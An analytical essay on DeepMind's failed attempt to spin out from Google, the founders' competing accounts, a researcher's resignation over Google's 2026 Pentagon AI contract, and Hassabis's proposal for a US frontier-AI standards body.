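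Millicosm complains that the book tells a "Google dumb, Demis smart" story and plays down how much Google invented. Hindsight may have made the review harsher, since it came out just after Hassabis had stepped back from running DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers described that change to Fortune (2026) as a further loss of independence. The complaint still matters for the talks, because Pichai's side of the negotiation most needs explaining and The Chip Letter describes his and Page's appearances in the book as cameos. Mallaby reports the reason Pichai gave in 2016, but neither the extract nor Pan's summary shows what Google's executives said to one another before they offered $15 billion, or why they then let the offer lapse.

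Suleyman is the best check on Hassabis's account. The Critic calls him "a rare note of scepticism" in the book and says he was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. The two men are estranged, so a date or term of the deal that both confirm is fairly safe. But their agreement is much weaker evidence about what Google intended, because both negotiated for DeepMind and Suleyman announced a deal at Aviemore that Google had not approved.

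## What Hassabis, Suleyman and Google have said on the record

### Hassabis's verdict on the talks

Interviews in which Hassabis directly addresses the 2021 news report are hard to find. His fullest comment on the failed talks is in Mallaby's biography, where he explains why he stopped looking for safety in legal structures. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the company that year, quotes the passage at length to argue against it.

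Hassabis told Mallaby that the founders had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that the safeguards would hold whether or not Google's executives behaved well, but he found this very difficult in practice. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ...", and that people writing a safety charter would probably draw the lines in the wrong places because they have to fix its principles years in advance. Bargaining for protection against Google also damaged trust between the two sides and took energy that could have gone into building it. So Hassabis tried "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He argued that someone who has worked successfully with Google's executives is included when a safety question comes up and can help decide it.

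He called this growing up, a move from idealist to realist, and thought Suleyman might have done the same. According to Mallaby, Suleyman agreed that the talks had been futile.

Hassabis's point about charters is a good argument against a list of banned uses, but a weaker one against the founders' actual plan, in which a board and trustees would have judged cases as they arose. To reject that plan, he also needs his claim about boards, which is a prediction about how people behave under pressure. OpenAI's board is poor support for that prediction, because it did act in a crisis. It failed because it could not keep Altman out after firing him, which is a different reason to doubt boards.

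The last step depends on how much an insider can do when he disagrees with the chief executive. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to this view only after Google had turned him down. Hassabis may be right, but Google's refusal gave him a good reason to want to believe it.

### Suleyman's account

Suleyman gave his version in a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast about global risks. He had left Google the year before to found Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, and he was promoting *The Coming Wave*, his book with Michael Bhaskar. The host, Rob Wiblin, said Suleyman describes in the book how his efforts to involve more people in decisions about AI "more or less came to naught".

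Suleyman said the founders had tried to spin DeepMind out as a global interest company, limited by guarantee. It would have had a legal duty to consider all its stakeholders, and its charter would have set an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI.

One of the negotiators had therefore publicly confirmed the name and the legal form a year before Olson published *Supremacy*. Those parts of the story do not depend on anonymous sources. But Olson and Mallaby could both have heard the interview, so their agreement on these terms is weaker evidence than it seems.

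Suleyman explained the failure quite differently, blaming the collapse of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, Google's short-lived outside panel of 2019. He said he and his colleagues had spent two years getting it started. Its members had no legal power to block a technology and knew only what the company showed them, but he considered it a real first step. It fell apart after a campaign against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Suleyman said Alphabet "got cold feet" because it expected the same to happen to the global interest company.

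The dates are a problem for this explanation. According to Mallaby, Pichai objected to the spin-out in 2016 and the $15 billion deal collapsed in April 2018, so a row in 2019 cannot have caused either. It could explain why nothing came of the plan after that, a period which Mallaby's published extract barely covers. If Suleyman remembered correctly, some version of the plan was still under consideration in 2019. Or he may have confused several refusals and remembered the most vivid cause.

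This explanation is also convenient, since it puts much of the blame on campaigners and none on how the founders negotiated. But Suleyman was also somewhat critical of Google, calling it "sort of well-intentioned." Of his ten years of trying to get outside oversight, he said, "Naturally, power doesn't want that."

In an interview that same month, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he also spoke approvingly of AI companies, including Inflection, that had set themselves up as public benefit corporations to experiment with governance and incentives. His later verdict that the effort was futile is best read as applying to bargaining with Google, because in 2023 he still thought a new company could usefully write such duties into its own constitution.

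When Wiblin asked how laboratories could get more input from society, Suleyman said he was "really stuck". He said academics who inspected a laboratory's models might soon take what they had learned to a competitor. He preferred professional security testers, who have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. He looked to governments and regulation to address the larger dangers.

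### Google's public statements

In its May 2021 statement, DeepMind referred to its operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Google has since published several messages to staff about DeepMind's place in the company, but Pichai doesn't explain in any of them why he refused to let it separate. Public accounts of his reasons come mainly from the people he refused and the writers who interviewed them. Those people give three reasons: the money Google had already spent, the importance of AI to its products, and the fear of another public dispute over a board.

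One of Google's own messages supports the second reason. In *Bringing together two world-class AI teams* (2023), Pichai wrote that Google had been "an AI-first company since 2016" because it saw AI as the most significant way to deliver on its mission. According to Mallaby, Pichai told the founders by phone in 2016 that AI had become too central to spin out. Pichai's message came seven years later, however, and was not about the talks.

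Pichai wrote the message to announce the merger of DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. Hassabis was to lead the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In a note to staff that DeepMind published, he argued that building more general AI safely required greater speed, stronger collaboration and simpler decision-making. He also announced a scientific board to oversee the direction of the research, led by Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior researchers. Hassabis, Legg and three other colleagues would choose its members from across the merged organisation. Hassabis mentioned no outside members, although the founders had once negotiated for a board on which a third of the members were independent.

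The merger nevertheless gave Hassabis a much larger organisation to run. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger in April 2024 with speeding up work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The team behind the consumer Gemini app later moved under Hassabis too, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*.

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while still leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind, including Gemini, frontier research and the app, and now reports to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and work closely with Pichai on AGI.

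Pichai presented the new role as one he and Hassabis had long been discussing. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that it followed model delays and several prominent departures, and Fortune later reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months. These accounts are compatible, since Hassabis could have wanted the role for some time and the delays could have persuaded Pichai to make the change then.

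According to the same message, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat to start an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. This recalled the old negotiations with DeepMind, because Google was willing to fund a research company with a public-interest legal form. But backing a new company started by departing employees is much easier than releasing a laboratory whose models Google's own products depend on.

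### Did a seat at the table work?

The merger is the best evidence for Hassabis's approach. If DeepMind had left in 2017, he would have had no say over the models that Google Brain later built. Because he stayed, he came to direct the development of nearly all of Google's most advanced AI, along with the app through which the public uses it.

Turner's essay makes the most detailed case against it. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner feared that this would permit autonomous weapons and automated profiling of citizens, and he spent months trying to stop Google from agreeing. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean. Dean publicly supported Anthropic, a rival, when it sued the Pentagon over the consequences of refusing such terms.

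Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google would not supply AI for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, or for turning bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose any such decision.

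On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to subordinates, who said he would not hear back for months. He never received an evaluation. On 27 April news broke that Google had signed a classified agreement under which the Pentagon could use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract included a sentence stating that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also denied Google any right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner, who considers the limits unenforceable, resigned.

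Turner replies to Hassabis that an insider faces the same pressure as a board member, with worse incentives and less transparency. The insider owns shares, has friends among the executives and thinks of himself as part of the company. Turner argues that if Hassabis's seat were worth what he claimed, the contract should have contained at least one binding limit.

Turner is describing his own failed campaign, and he deliberately leaves out most of what people told him in private, so readers cannot check how hard anyone tried. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also reports one success for Google's internal procedures. The company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

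The contract is also hard to use as a test of Hassabis's influence because he may not have wanted the limits. In an interview that Turner quotes, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the promise, made when Google bought DeepMind, that its technology would not serve military purposes. He said he did not think so. He also said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and that AI companies needed to work with governments. If he held the same view in April 2026, the contract is not evidence that Pichai ignored him.

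That defence relies on people with influence not changing their minds, however, and the founders had wanted safeguards that would hold even if they did. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. According to Turner, Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract because of them. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without those prohibitions. He maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the underlying test was always whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replies that a principle is something a person commits to in advance so as not to talk himself out of it later.

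Hassabis could cite the same history as proof that the limits Google set in 2018 were no longer the right ones by 2025. But those limits did restrain Google for a time, and Google could remove them without anyone else's consent. Under the founders' plan, independent trustees would have had some part in the decision.

Independence would have given DeepMind's leaders the power to refuse the Pentagon, but they might not have used it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was a subsidiary of a big technology company. Anthropic held to its limits, but OpenAI signed, although Turner thinks its terms were stronger than Google's. By Olson's account, DeepMind's founders had also never settled which weapons uses Alphabet's licence would forbid.

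The change of August 2026 also tests the approach, because influence built on personal trust depends on a particular person holding a particular job. As chair, Hassabis can only advise on Gemini. He may be just as persuasive in his new role, and he has more time for questions about AGI, but a board with a legal right to be consulted would not have to rely on his persuasiveness.

### A regulator instead of a company board

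Three weeks before the change, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body to oversee the most advanced AI models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios in an interview that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the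 body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised Hassabis' idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release.

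The proposal is odd coming from a man who had told Mallaby that "safety isn't about governance structures". It does answer his old objection that someone would have to draw the right lines years in advance, because the body would revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. His other objection, that board members might fail to do the right thing in a crisis, applies to this board as much as to any other. Its members would also depend on money from the companies they were judging.

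There are still good reasons to trust a regulator more than a company board. Google could ignore or dissolve its own board, but not a public body with legal powers. A regulator can also bind every laboratory, so that a company that slows down does not just lose to its rivals. Hassabis could not get that from Google, however much its executives trusted him, and a spin-out would not have given it to DeepMind's founders either. He can consistently doubt company boards and want a national one, provided he drops the general claim about governance structures.

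The voluntary stage is harder to defend, since it would rely on the goodwill of companies in what he himself calls an extremely intense race. The proposal also would not have addressed Turner's complaint, because the body would examine a model's capabilities before release, whereas Turner wanted to limit what a particular customer could do with the model afterwards.
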